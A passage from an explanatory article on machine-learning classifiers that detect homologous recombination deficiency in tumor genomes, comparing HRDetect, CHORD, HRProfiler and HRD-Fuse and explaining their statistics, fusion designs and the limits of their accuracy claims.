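SBS8, another flat signature, is more common in tumors without BRCA1 or BRCA2, but its weight is so small that it hardly affects the result.

Some tumors have thousands of times more substitutions than duplications, so HRDetect first puts its inputs on a common scale. It takes the natural logarithm, which keeps very large counts from dominating, and then compares the result with a reference group of tumors:

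**x = (ln(count + 1) − mean) ÷ standard deviation**

The mean and standard deviation come from the logarithms in the reference group. An x of 0 is average, and an x of 2 is two standard deviations above average. Microhomology deletions enter as a proportion of small insertions and deletions instead of a count, but go through the same steps. HRDetect then uses logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability:

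**P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆))**

Each w is a weight, e is about 2.718, and b is a constant that sets the probability for a tumor with average values on every input. The next table shows the calculation for a simplified model with three inputs, where b is −2. All the numbers, including the weights, are invented.

| Input | Count | ln(count + 1) | Mean | Standard deviation | x | Weight | Weight × x |
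|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBS3 substitutions | 2,980 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Short duplications | 54 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deletions under 100 kilobases | 19 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The weighted sum is −2 + 3.0 + 1.0 − 0.4 = 1.6, so P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.6) = 0.83. This tumor would be positive because P is above HRDetect's cutoff of 0.7. If the tumor had an average number of SBS3 substitutions, the sum would fall to −1.4 and P to 0.20.

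To choose the weights, Davies and colleagues used a method called the lasso, which minimizes this quantity:

**total error = prediction error + λ × (sum of the weights)**

The second term is a penalty, and λ sets its size. An input keeps a weight above zero only if it improves the predictions by more than it adds to the penalty. The lasso reduced 21 candidate inputs to six. The team also ruled out negative weights so that many mutations from an unrelated process could not cancel the evidence for HRD.

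At the 0.7 cutoff, HRDetect identified 76 of the 77 deficient tumors (98.7%), with an AUROC of 0.98. These figures are inflated because the model was trained on the same tumors. Among 80 new breast cancers, it identified six of the seven with biallelic BRCA loss. Among 73 ovarian cancers, it gave high scores to all 30 with known BRCA loss or methylation, and among 96 pancreatic cancers, it gave high scores to all five with biallelic BRCA loss. Another 16 ovarian and six pancreatic cancers had high scores without confirmed BRCA loss. These could be false positives or tumors whose repair defect has another cause.

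Using a breast cancer model on other cancers is also a problem because the score depends on the reference group. If the mean for SBS3 in the invented example were 7.0 instead of 6.0, the same tumor would have an x of 1.0 for that input and a weighted sum of 0.1. Its probability would fall from 0.83 to 0.52, below the cutoff.

*A subset of lung cancer cases* describes this effect in real data. When the lung cancers were standardized together with the original breast cancers, one of the two squamous lung tumors suspected of BRCA2 deficiency scored above 0.7. Standardizing on lung cancers alone generally gave higher scores. Neither reference group is obviously right. Davies and colleagues had already suggested that HRDetect might need adjusting for each tissue once more samples became available.

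### CHORD

Nguyen and colleagues designed CHORD for many cancer types from the start. They drew on 3,824 metastatic tumors whose genomes the Dutch Hartwig Medical Foundation had sequenced. CHORD uses the relative counts of 29 types of mutation instead of signatures and a reference group. The types are six kinds of substitution, seven kinds of small insertion or deletion, and 16 kinds of structural variant. CHORD calculates the proportions separately within each class.

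With proportions, the total number of mutations matters less. A tumor with 40 microhomology deletions among 200 small insertions and deletions has a proportion of 20%, and so does one with 400 among 2,000. But another process can dilute the evidence. In microsatellite instability, a fault in a different repair system adds many small insertions and deletions to repetitive DNA. If the first tumor gained 3,800 of these, its proportion would drop from 20% to 1%, even though it still had all 40 microhomology deletions. Nguyen and colleagues therefore excluded tumors with microsatellite instability. They also required at least 50 small insertions and deletions and at least 30 structural variants before accepting a positive result.

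CHORD is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether microhomology deletions make up more than a certain proportion of small insertions and deletions. The answers lead to one of three classes: BRCA1-deficient, BRCA2-deficient or proficient. The training program builds each tree from a different random sample of tumors and picks each test from a new random selection of features, so the trees tend to make different errors. The probability of a class is the share of trees that predict it.

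Suppose 150 trees in a forest of 500 classify a tumor as BRCA1-deficient, 125 as BRCA2-deficient and 225 as proficient. The probability of HRD is the sum of the first two shares, 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. This is above CHORD's cutoff of 0.5, so CHORD classifies the tumor as having HRD, even though "proficient" is the most common classification among the trees.

CHORD's training set contained 35 BRCA1-deficient, 89 BRCA2-deficient and 1,902 proficient tumors. Nguyen and colleagues labeled a tumor deficient only if it had completely lost one of the BRCA genes or had clear damage to both copies of one. A proficient tumor had no deletion, loss of heterozygosity or known harmful mutation in either gene. The other 1,798 tumors fit neither group. CHORD's accuracy figures therefore apply to the clearer cases, but a hospital would also have to test tumors like the rest.

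With so few BRCA1-deficient examples, a model could perform well in training while learning little from them. The team tried different combinations of leaving out some proficient tumors and repeating some BRCA1-deficient ones, then kept the combination with the highest AUPRC.

They also looked for tumors with misleading labels. A BRCA-deficient tumor might have regained homologous recombination through a reversion mutation, and a BRCA-proficient one might have lost a different repair gene. The team ran cross-validation 100 times, training on nine-tenths of the tumors and predicting the rest in each round. They removed deficient tumors that CHORD classified as having HRD in fewer than 60 of the 100 runs, and proficient tumors that it classified as having HRD in more than 40. This probably removed some mislabeled tumors, but it may also have removed correctly labeled ones with unusual scars.

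To keep the filtering from inflating the results, Nguyen and colleagues ran the whole procedure inside another round of cross-validation. The AUROC of 0.98 and AUPRC of 0.87 therefore come from tumors that were not used in training or filtering for the model that scored them.

The team then tested CHORD on two outside collections, again using only tumors with clear BRCA status. One had 365 primary breast cancers, which researchers had earlier used to develop and evaluate HRDetect. The other, from the Pan-Cancer Analysis of Whole Genomes (PCAWG) project, had 1,172 primary tumors of various types. In both, the AUROC was about 0.98 or higher and the AUPRC was above 0.93. AUPRC tends to be higher when positive cases are more common, and BRCA loss affected roughly a fifth of the breast cancers but only 6% of the training set, so the rise from 0.87 does not necessarily mean that CHORD performed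 better on new data.

Most of the deficient tumors in the training set were ovarian, breast or prostate cancers, so CHORD might have learned patterns peculiar to those tissues. To check, Nguyen and colleagues removed one cancer type at a time, trained a new model on the others and tested it on the removed type. They grouped together cancers with few BRCA-deficient cases. Overall, the models wrongly classified fewer than 2% of proficient tumors as having HRD and missed fewer than 6% of deficient ones. They missed a larger share in biliary (bile duct), lung and some rarer cancers. The check matters most for cancers like these, because CHORD was trained on few deficient examples of them, but there were too few such tumors to show whether it really works less well there.

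The 5,122 patients in the team's final analysis came from Hartwig (3,504) and PCAWG (1,618). Ovarian, breast, prostate and pancreatic cancers accounted for 85% of the 310 cases of HRD. The rates differed between early and advanced disease:

| Cancer type | Primary tumors with HRD | Metastatic tumors with HRD |
|---|---|---|
| Ovarian | 52% | 30% |
| Breast | 24% | 12% |
| Prostate | 5.6% | 13% |
| Pancreatic | 7.3% | 13% |

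One possible explanation is that women with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer get tested and treated earlier, so fewer of their cancers spread. But the two collections also recruited patients differently, and Nguyen and colleagues could not separate these effects.

Researchers still use these older methods. In *Integrating breast tumour homologous recombination deficiency status*, Fortuno, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran HRDetect, CHORD and the HRD score on 350 breast cancers to help judge whether uncertain inherited BRCA variants are harmful. They used the usual cutoffs of 0.7, 0.5 and 42, respectively. CHORD was especially useful because it distinguishes BRCA1-type from BRCA2-type HRD.

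### The Weill Cornell study

In January 2026, researchers led by Weill Cornell Medicine and NewYork-Presbyterian reported results from another whole-genome classifier, owned by the company Isabl. They applied it to 580 tumor samples from 453 patients, each with a matching sample of normal tissue. ecancer's *Whole-genome sequencing may optimise PARP inhibitor use* (2026) says the samples came from a joint precision medicine program with Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines.

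The ASCO Post's *Whole-Genome Sequencing–Based Classifier Better Predicts Homologous Recombination Deficiency Across Cancer Types* reports HRD in 21% of breast cancers, 20% of pancreatic and bile duct cancers, 17% of gynecologic cancers, 9% of prostate cancers, 2% of upper digestive tract cancers and 1% of other cancers. The breast and prostate figures fall between CHORD's rates for primary and metastatic tumors. The gynecologic figure is harder to compare because that category can include uterine and cervical cancers as well as ovarian cancer.

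Of the HRD cases, 24% had no BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutation. The team found biallelic mutations in other repair genes, including FANCF, FANCC and XRCC2. Nguyen and colleagues had also found two patients with HRD and biallelic loss of XRCC2, too few to establish a statistical association.

The Weill Cornell researchers trained the algorithm on their own patients and validated it on data from the International Cancer Genome Consortium. They concluded that it predicted HRD better than standard tests, partly because some patients' responses to treatment contradicted their standard test results. However, The ASCO Post mentions only "several cases" of this, and ecancer says the approach shows "early promise." Isabl's classifier is also proprietary, so other groups cannot check it as easily as CHORD, which is free to download.

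### Exomes and combined data

Whole-genome sequencing remains expensive, and many large cancer collections contain only exomes, which cover 1–1.5% of the genome. Exomes miss most structural variants and contain far fewer small mutations than whole genomes. When Davies and colleagues ran HRDetect on exome data, its sensitivity fell from 98.7% to 46.8%. Retraining it on exomes raised sensitivity to 73%, but the retrained version also classified 12 tumors as deficient that the whole-genome version had not.

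Abbasi, Steele and colleagues (2025), in *HRProfiler Detects Homologous Recombination Deficiency in Breast and Ovarian Cancers*, dealt with this by choosing only features that both exomes and whole genomes can provide. HRProfiler has six, and four of them point toward HRD:

- deletions of at least five letters with microhomology
- stretches of 1–40 megabases with loss of heterozygosity
- stretches of 10–40 megabases with extra copies, in which both parents' versions remain
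- changes from C to G before a T.

The other two inputs are evidence against HRD. One is the amount of DNA in segments over 40 megabases long that still have both parents' versions and two to four copies in total. Such segments are typical of stable genomes. The other is C-to-T changes before a G, which accumulate with age. HRDetect has no inputs that count against HRD, because its weights cannot be negative.

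HRProfiler uses a linear support vector machine, which also calculates a weighted sum of the features. Training sets the weights to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes, while allowing some tumors to fall on the wrong side. Abbasi and colleagues trained one version on 371 breast cancer whole genomes, another on 672 breast cancer exomes and a third on 182 ovarian cancer exomes. The AUROC was above 0.90 in every breast and ovarian test set. When the team discarded everything outside the exons from 145 breast cancer whole genomes, HRProfiler's classification changed for only nine tumors.

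The labels make these results less independent than they appear. In the training data, a tumor counted as having HRD if it had a BRCA defect or a high enough HRD score. Loss of heterozygosity contributes to that score and is also one of HRProfiler's inputs, so the model may partly have learned to reproduce the older test. The cutoff score was 42 for breast cancer but 63 for ovarian cancer. An ovarian tumor with intact BRCA genes and a score of 50 would therefore count as HR-proficient in this study but as having HRD under myChoice.

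*Tissue specificity and chromosomal alterations shape divergent immune programs in HRD tumors* (Gulhan, Barras and colleagues, 2025) introduced CSI-HRD to label HRD in more than 10,000 tumors from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, for a study of how HRD relates to inflammation. Most of these tumors had exomes and array data but no whole genome, so CSI-HRD combines the HRD score from the arrays with three measures from the exomes. One is the output of SigMA, an earlier program that estimates SBS3 from small numbers of mutations. The other two are the counts of deletions of at least five letters with and without microhomology.

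CSI-HRD uses gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each new tree corrects errors of the earlier ones. Gulhan and colleagues trained one model on all cancer types and others on individual types. The combined model had more examples to learn from, and the separate ones could adapt to differences between tissues. A tumor counted as having HRD if it scored high on both the combined model and the one for its cancer type, and as HR-proficient if it scored low on both. The 3.5% in between were called "HRD-low." The team labeled 59 tumors with biallelic BRCA loss as having HRD regardless of their scores.

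CSI-HRD agreed with HRDetect on 91.5% of 797 tumors that also had whole-genome results. High agreement is easy to achieve when most tumors are HR-proficient. For example, if HRDetect had classified 10% of these tumors as having HRD, a program that labeled every tumor HR-proficient would have agreed with it on 90% of them.

Gulhan and colleagues found HRD in 10.5% of tumors, including 59.3% of ovarian cancers and 55.8% of triple-negative breast cancers, which lack three common drug targets. Of the tumors with HRD, 64.6% had no BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutation, compared with 24% in the Weill Cornell study. Differences between the two groups of patients probably explain some of this gap. CSI-HRD may also find more true cases with other causes, or it may produce more false positives, but the percentages alone can't show which.

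In *Detecting homologous recombination deficiency for breast cancer through integrative analysis*, Zhu, Eason and colleagues (2025) trained five random forest models on the same 1,404 breast cancers to measure how much each type of data helps detect the defect. The simplest model used only total copy numbers, which are cheap to measure. Others added parent-specific copy numbers, which reveal loss of heterozygosity, or signatures of small mutations.

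BRCA status was unclear in many of the training tumors, so the team used semi-supervised learning. The program first trains on the tumors with known labels and predicts labels for the others. It then adds its most confident predictions to the training set as if they were known labels, and repeats the process. This makes use of tumors that Nguyen and colleagues had to leave out of CHORD's training set, but a wrong prediction made with high confidence in an early round can be added as a label and cause more errors in later rounds.

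Zhu and colleagues tested the models on breast cancers from Genomics England, a UK sequencing program. Of these, 166 had BRCA loss or methylation and 1,050 had neither. The team could not determine the status of another 1,748, so the table excludes them.

| Data in the model | AUROC | AUPRC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total copy numbers | 0.778 | 0.412 | 59% | 40% |
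| Total and parent-specific copy numbers | 0.904 | 0.728 | 49% | 83% |
| Small mutations | 0.886 | 0.694 | 65% | 63% |
| Small mutations and total copy numbers | 0.911 | 0.732 | 75% | 58% |
| Small mutations, total and parent-specific copy numbers | 0.930 | 0.783 | 70% | 78% |

Random guessing would give an AUPRC of 0.14. Adding parent-specific copy numbers to total copy numbers raised the AUPRC by 0.32, but then adding small mutations raised it by only 0.06. Different data types often reflect the same underlying damage, which may be why each adds less when the model already has the others. The HRD score alone had an AUROC of 0.940, slightly higher than the full model's, but its AUPRC of 0.752 was lower.

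Sensitivity and positive predictive value also depend on the cutoffs. Zhu and colleagues chose a cutoff for each model, between 0.296 and 0.450, that best balanced the two measures in the training data. That balance did not always hold for new patients. In the Genomics England data, for example, the model with both kinds of copy number missed just over half of the tumors with BRCA loss or methylation, despite its AUROC of 0.904.

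## What is HRD-Fuse, and what has been reported about it?

HRD-Fuse combines several classes of mutation from a tumor's whole genome. Jason Pitt's team at the Cancer Science Institute of Singapore developed it and published the work in *Nature Genetics*. This account is based on the university's announcement, not the journal article.

Before HRD-Fuse, Pitt's group produced the breast cancer copy-number signatures described above and reported in 2018 that HRD was common in Nigerian breast cancers.

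### What NUS reports

According to NUS, HRD-Fuse combines four major classes of DNA change and detects HRD in tumors that other tools miss. Its advantage over them was greatest in cancers not associated with BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations. The team also fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrower task) to predict whether patients would respond to platinum chemotherapy. NUS says it is more than twice as accurate as competing tools at this task. The model can show which layers of DNA damage drive each prediction.

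NUS does not name the four classes. They are probably substitutions, small insertions and deletions, structural variants and copy-number changes, because researchers usually look for HRD in those classes.

The announcement also lacks most of the details needed to judge the results. NUS doesn't say how many patients the team studied, which cancer types it tested or which tools it used for comparison. It doesn't name the measure of accuracy or give any error ranges. It also doesn't explain how the team decided which tumors really had HRD, or whether "response" meant that a tumor shrank, the patient lived longer or something else.

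The treatment result concerns only platinum. NUS suggests that HRD-Fuse could also help more patients benefit from PARP inhibitors, but doesn't report testing this. The team is exploring clinical validation with local hospitals and wants to use the same approach for other clinical predictions.

Pitt argues that existing tools rely on a narrow subset of the available clues. This is only partly true of HRDetect, whose six inputs cover all four of the usual classes but capture very little from each. Copy-number changes, for example, enter only through the HRD score. CHORD has 29 inputs but does not use copy-number changes. A model that kept more detail could therefore find evidence that both tools discard. The gain might be small, though, since Zhu and colleagues found that adding small mutations to detailed copy-number data improved their breast cancer model only slightly.

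### How a multiview model combines data

NUS calls HRD-Fuse a multiview model. A view is one kind of data about a sample, so a tumor's substitutions could be one view and its structural variants another. *From Classical Machine Learning to Emerging Foundation Models* (Muneer, Waqas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three basic designs by the stage at which the model combines the views.

Suppose a tumor has 60 microhomology deletions, 40 other small deletions, 30 short duplications, and 70 other structural variants. In early fusion, the researchers put all four numbers in one list and give it to a single model. HRDetect and CHORD both work roughly like this.

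Intermediate fusion first summarizes each view separately. One part of the model might learn to reduce the first two numbers to 0.6, the share of deletions with microhomology, while another reduces the last two to 0.3. A final part then calculates the probability of HRD from both summaries. In practice, the model learns whatever summaries help it predict correctly, and they may have no simple meaning.

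In late fusion, each view has its own model, and only the models' predictions are combined. If the deletion model gives a probability of 0.8 and the structural variant model gives 0.4, averaging them gives 0.6. Everall and colleagues' rule, which requires at least two of three signatures, is a simple form of late fusion by majority vote.

Early fusion lets a model use any combination of inputs, but the list of inputs can become very long. *Detecting HRD in whole-genome and whole-exome sequenced breast and ovarian cancers* (Abbasi, Steele and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the HRProfiler study, started with 96 types of substitution, 83 types of small insertion or deletion and 48 types of copy-number change. Adding the 32 types of structural variant from *Long-molecule scars of backup DNA repair in BRCA1- and BRCA2-deficient cancers* would make 259 inputs, more than twice the number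 of BRCA-deficient tumors in CHORD's training set. With so many inputs and so few examples, a model can easily find patterns that separate the training tumors by chance but don't hold in new ones.

Intermediate fusion can reduce this problem. If a model summarized each of the four views in two numbers, its final part would receive eight inputs instead of 259, although the model would still have to learn how to make the summaries. *Multi-view mid fusion* (Houthuys, 2025) compared the three designs on simulated data with 210 training samples and between 80 and 2,400 features. Intermediate fusion had an advantage when features outnumbered samples, even when the views were created artificially by splitting one list of features. However, Houthuys defines intermediate fusion broadly, to include training a separate model for each view while pushing the models to agree, and data from real tumors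 are messier than simulated data.

Late fusion lets each view have the type of model that suits it best, but no model can learn how the views relate to each other. Suppose a tumor without HRD has many microhomology deletions because of radiotherapy, but few structural variants. The deletion model might give a probability of 0.9 and the structural variant model 0.2, for an average of 0.55. With a cutoff of 0.5, this would be a false positive. A model trained on both views could learn that this combination often occurs without HRD.

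Weighting the predictions doesn't necessarily help. In *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026), which tested all three designs on patient records, the late fusion model weighted each prediction by the AUPRC of the model that made it. If the deletion model had an AUPRC of 0.8 and the structural variant model 0.4, their weights would be two-thirds and one-third. The combined probability for the irradiated tumor would rise from 0.55 to 0.67. A second model trained on the separate predictions could do better, but it still wouldn't use the original data.

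Some methods fall between these designs. *Cooperative learning for multiview analysis* (2021) describes one that adds a penalty when the views lead to different predictions:

**total error = prediction error + ρ × disagreement between views**

With ρ at 0, the method is a form of early fusion. In ordinary linear regression, setting ρ to 1 gives the average of separate models, which is late fusion. Values in between let the views inform each other while still encouraging agreement.

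Encouraging agreement between views makes sense for HRD because many look-alikes affect mainly one class of mutation. But Muneer and colleagues warn that it can suppress a real signal that appears in only one view. A tumor with clear microhomology deletions and few copy-number changes may still have HRD. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) also describes hybrid models, which join data at more than one stage. NUS does not say which design HRD-Fuse uses.

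### Why fine-tuning helps when outcome data are scarce

Training a model to predict response to platinum requires data from patients who received the drug, whose tumors have been sequenced, and whose outcomes are known. Abbasi and colleagues note that such data are limited, especially for whole genomes. Their own whole-genome comparison of outcomes after chemotherapy included 145 patients, all with triple-negative breast cancer. *Expanding the Use of PARP Inhibitors as Monotherapy and in Combination* describes a test of HRDetect in advanced breast cancer that included only 33 platinum-treated patients.

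A new logistic regression model trained on those 33 patients, using all 259 types of mutation, would have 260 numbers to set, one weight for each type and a constant. With far more numbers to set than patients, it could almost certainly fit the 33 outcomes perfectly even if none of the mutations had anything to do with platinum.

Fine-tuning starts with a model that has already learned from a larger set of tumors. For HRD, the model could first learn to separate HR-deficient tumors from HR-proficient ones, which doesn't require treatment outcomes. In an invented example, if the model had learned to summarize each tumor in eight numbers, the researchers could leave that part unchanged and retrain only the final step, setting nine numbers instead of 260. NUS doesn't say how the team fine-tuned HRD-Fuse.

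*PDO Drug Screening Data for Evaluating and Training AI Drug Response Prediction* (2026) gives a real example. The researchers wanted to predict how patient-derived organoids, small tumor models grown from patients' cells, would respond to drugs. They had far more data on ordinary cancer cell lines, so they trained their models on cell lines first and then continued with organoids alone. Mixing the two might have achieved little, because organoids would have made up a very small fraction of the training data. During the organoid stage, they updated only the later layers of a neural network, and they added new trees to a decision-tree model while keeping the existing ones.

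Researchers can also retrain the whole model. For intermediate fusion, the metastasis study first trained only the new layers that joined the views, then trained the whole model together. Retraining the whole model lets it adapt more, but makes overfitting more likely when there are few patients.

The first stage may not need any labels. In *Sample-Efficient Adaptation of Drug-Response Models to Patient Tumors*, Jimenez Cortes, Lalanda and Vega (2026) first trained a model to compress and reconstruct unlabeled data on cells and drugs, then trained it on drug responses in cell lines, and finally on a small number of patient tumors. The model needed less patient data than one trained in a single phase because it improved faster with each added patient, but the two were about equally accurate on standard cell-line tests.

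Fine-tuning can still fail with too few examples. *PRET is a few-shot system for pan-cancer recognition without example training* (2026) compares methods for recognizing cancers in microscope images. With one labeled example of each kidney cancer subtype, a fine-tuned version of TITAN, a large image model, had an AUROC of 0.61. PRET, which uses the examples without changing the model's parameters, reached 0.95. One example per class is an extreme case, and HRD-Fuse's team presumably had many more patients, but the risk is hard to judge without knowing how many.

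A tumor that has regained homologous recombination may no longer respond to platinum, but a model trained only to recognize HRD would probably still classify it as deficient because its genome carries scars from the earlier defect. A model trained on outcomes might learn to recognize some of these tumors, if the training data include enough of them and their genomes differ in a way the model can detect.

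### How a model can show what drove a prediction

The simplest models, such as HRDetect, are easy to explain because multiplying each input's weight by its value shows how much that input raised or lowered the score. In the earlier worked example, SBS3 affected the score most.

A random forest has no such weights. Nguyen and colleagues measured the importance of each of CHORD's inputs by how much accuracy fell when they disrupted it, for instance by shuffling its values between tumors. They found that microhomology deletions mattered most. This measure describes the model's behavior across many tumors, though, and a particular tumor's result may depend on something else.

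For a multiview model, researchers can remove one view at a time and recalculate the prediction. If a tumor's probability of HRD fell from 0.85 to 0.40 without small deletions but only to 0.80 without copy-number changes, the prediction would seem to depend mainly on the deletions. This method can be misleading when views overlap. Structural variants often cause copy-number changes, so a model that loses one view may recover much of the same evidence from the other. Each would then look unimportant when removed alone, even if removing both greatly changed the prediction.

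Another option is attention, in which the model itself decides how much each view should count for a given tumor. As Muneer and colleagues explain, it first gives each view a score, s, and then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

**weight of a view = e^s ÷ (sum of e^s over all views)**

If the four views had scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their weights would be about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, so the first view would contribute most to the combined summary. The weight does not show whether that view was evidence for or against HRD, since a view showing very stable chromosomes could also receive a high weight.

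All these methods explain the model rather than the tumor. If a classifier mistakes radiation damage for HRD, a good explanation will correctly show that it relied on microhomology deletions, but the prediction will still be wrong. The explanation can help a doctor notice the error, especially if the patient has had radiotherapy. NUS says that HRD-Fuse's explanations revealed the biology behind its advantage, but doesn't say which classes of mutation mattered most or how the team produced the explanations.

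### Is it the first AI model of its kind?

NUS presents HRD-Fuse as the first model to use AI and whole-genome data to predict HRD in "all cancer types." This claim is hard to reconcile with CHORD, the 2020 whole-genome classifier for many cancer types, because AI is usually defined to include machine learning. In *The Great Majority of Homologous Recombination Repair-Deficient Tumors*, Štancl, Hamel and colleagues (2022) describe both CHORD and HRDetect as machine-learning algorithms with high sensitivity for biallelic BRCA loss in all cancer types.

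*Long-molecule scars of backup DNA repair in BRCA1- and BRCA2-deficient cancers*, another precedent, describes random forests trained on 128 BRCA-deficient and 2,536 HR-proficient tumors of various cancer types. The Weill Cornell team also applied its whole-genome classifier to many cancer types before NUS announced HRD-Fuse.

The claim could be true in a narrower sense. "AI" might refer only to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, or "all cancer types" might mean that the team tested more types than anyone had before. NUS doesn't define either term, and it doesn't say whether HRD-Fuse is a neural network.

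The more important claim is that HRD-Fuse finds tumors that other tools miss. One reason to expect such tumors is that CHORD, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged, may underestimate HRD outside the main BRCA-associated cancers because its training data included few HR-deficient tumors of other types. NUS reports the largest improvement in those other cancers.

But extra positive results can be false. When Nguyen and colleagues compared CHORD with HRDetect on 1,526 primary tumors, the two models gave the same result for 1,506. Only CHORD detected HRD in eight of the remaining 20, and three of those eight had biallelic BRCA loss. None of the tumors in which only HRDetect detected HRD had such a loss. Some of these could have had HRD from another cause, such as promoter methylation, but others may have been false positives.

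The cutoff also matters, because a lower one finds more tumors with HRD but produces more false positives. A fair comparison would show how many more cases HRD-Fuse finds than the older tools when both produce the same share of false positives. NUS reports neither the number of additional cases nor the share of false positives.

### What could "more than twice as accurate" mean?

Accuracy usually means the share of answers that are correct. Because it can't exceed 100%, HRD-Fuse could be more than twice as accurate as its rivals only if they all scored below 50%. On a yes-or-no question, a tool that scores below 50% would do better if its users reversed its answers, so NUS may mean something else by "accurate."

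AUROC is also an unlikely candidate. Even a useless model scores 0.5 out of 1 (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*), so a model could more than double a rival's AUROC only if the rival did worse than random guessing.

AUPRC is more plausible because its baseline is the share of positive cases. If 20% of patients responded to platinum, random guessing would score 0.20, and a tool could more than double its score by improving from 0.35 to 0.75. If most patients responded, random guessing would score above 0.5, and doubling would again be impossible.

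Sensitivity could also double while overall accuracy barely changed. The table shows invented results for 100 patients who received platinum, of whom 20 responded.

| | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Responders identified | 6 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| False positives | 6 of 80 | 6 of 80 |
| Sensitivity | 30% | 65% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 68% |
| Share of all answers correct | 80% | 87% |

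The newer tool finds more than twice as many responders, which would be a real improvement for patients, but its overall accuracy is only seven percentage points higher. A tool that predicted no response for every patient would be right 80% of the time.

HRDetect and CHORD were trained to recognize BRCA loss, while the version of HRD-Fuse in this comparison was trained on patients' responses to platinum. If the competing tools were also trained on BRCA loss, HRD-Fuse could have outperformed them because of its training data, even if combining four classes of mutation added little. The researchers could separate the two effects by fine-tuning an older tool on the same patients and then testing both models on new ones. NUS doesn't say whether they did.

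### Why the same test can be reliable in one cancer and not in another

Even a precise accuracy figure for all cancers combined would not tell a particular patient how far to trust a positive result, because positive predictive value depends on how common HRD is in the patient's type of cancer. If p is the share of tumors with HRD, then:

**positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))**

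The next table applies this to a hypothetical classifier with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. NUS has not given HRD-Fuse's sensitivity or specificity. Each row describes 10,000 tumors.

| Share with HRD | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 6% | 540 | 188 | 74% |
| 60% | 5,400 | 80 | 99% |

All three situations are realistic. The Weill Cornell team found HRD in about 1% of tumors outside the main affected groups, and CHORD detected it in 6% of the patients tested overall. *Expanding the Use of PARP Inhibitors as Monotherapy and in Combination* reports high HRDetect scores in 58.6% of triple-negative breast cancers. If 1% of tumors have HRD, more than two-thirds of the positive results would be wrong, even though the classifier misclassifies only 2% of HR-proficient tumors.

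Negative results, by contrast, become less reliable as HRD becomes more common. When 1% of tumors have HRD, about 0.1% of negative results are wrong. When 60% have it, about 13% are wrong (600 missed tumors among 4,520 negative results).

The estimated share of tumors with HRD depends on the test. *Pan-cancer analysis of homologous recombination deficiency and homologous recombination repair–associated gene alterations* reports HRD scores of at least 42 in 13.7% of 9,262 Asian patients with 17 types of cancer, more than twice CHORD's overall figure. If 13.7% were the true share, the hypothetical classifier's positive predictive value would be 88% instead of 74%. The two studies had different patients, but some of the gap may come from tumors that score high even though their homologous recombination works.

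NUS reports that HRD-Fuse offers the greatest benefit in cancers not associated with BRCA mutations. HRD is often rare in these cancers, so a classifier needs very high specificity for its positive results to be reliable. For example, if 1% of tumors have HRD, a classifier with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.9% for 90% of its positive results to be correct.

Accuracy is also difficult to measure in such cancers. If a classifier detected 18 of 20 deficient tumors, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. With 180 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 85% and 94%. Specificity is uncertain too, since a classifier could produce no false positives among 300 HR-proficient tumors and still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, with 90% sensitivity and HRD in 1% of tumors, fewer than half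 of its positive results would be correct.

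## How can anyone tell that a test has found a real defect?

Suppose HRD-Fuse classifies a tumor as having HRD, while HRDetect and CHORD classify it as HR-proficient. HRD-Fuse may have found a case that the older tools miss, or its result may be a false positive. Friends of Cancer Research, a US nonprofit that organizes comparisons of HRD tests, acknowledges that HRD has no gold standard, meaning a test reliable enough to settle such disagreements.

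### How training labels shape a classifier

Developers usually train and test their classifiers on tumors with known BRCA status instead. But a tumor with working BRCA genes can have HRD from another cause, such as RAD51C methylation. Labeling that tumor HR-proficient trains the classifier not to count its genomic scars as evidence of HRD.

The labels also distort the measured accuracy. In an invented example, 60 of 1,000 tumors have HRD. BRCA loss causes 36 of these cases, and the other 24 have a cause the researchers did not test for.

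| | Classifier that finds only BRCA loss | Classifier that finds every case |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 36 | 60 |
| Positive results with BRCA loss | 36 | 36 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 100% | 60% |
| True positive predictive value | 100% | 100% |
| True sensitivity | 60% | 100% |

The researchers can calculate only the apparent value, so the better classifier looks much worse.

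A classifier trained on BRCA loss can still detect other causes that leave similar scars, such as the loss of PALB2 or RAD51C. It would probably miss a cause that left different scars, and an accuracy test based on BRCA status would not reveal the mistake.

Another problem with labeling tumors by their scars is that a model can match the labels even if the labels are wrong. In *Regulators of homologous recombination deficiency identified by machine learning*, Valieris, Rosa and colleagues (2025) combined SBS3, ID6, CN17 and the three parts of the HRD score into a single number, which they treated as the ground truth. They then trained a model to predict it from copy-number changes, mutations, methylation and gene activity in more than 8,000 patients. The model's AUROC of 0.93 shows that it can reproduce the number, but this doesn't establish that the number identifies HRD. Copy-number data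 also went into both the model and its labels, as with HRProfiler. For a yes-or-no label, the team counted every tumor above the median as positive, which makes about half of all tumors HRD-positive, compared with 6% for CHORD.

### How many positive results have no known cause?

In earlier studies, 30–40% of the tumors that HRDetect or CHORD classified as having HRD had no known genetic cause for it. Štancl and colleagues suspected two technical reasons: most whole-genome studies had little or no methylation data, and they applied one cutoff to every type of cancer.

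The team collected HRDetect and CHORD scores for 828 tumors: 371 breast, 391 pancreatic and 66 ovarian. Of these, 163 had biallelic loss of a homologous recombination gene, including losses that involved promoter methylation.

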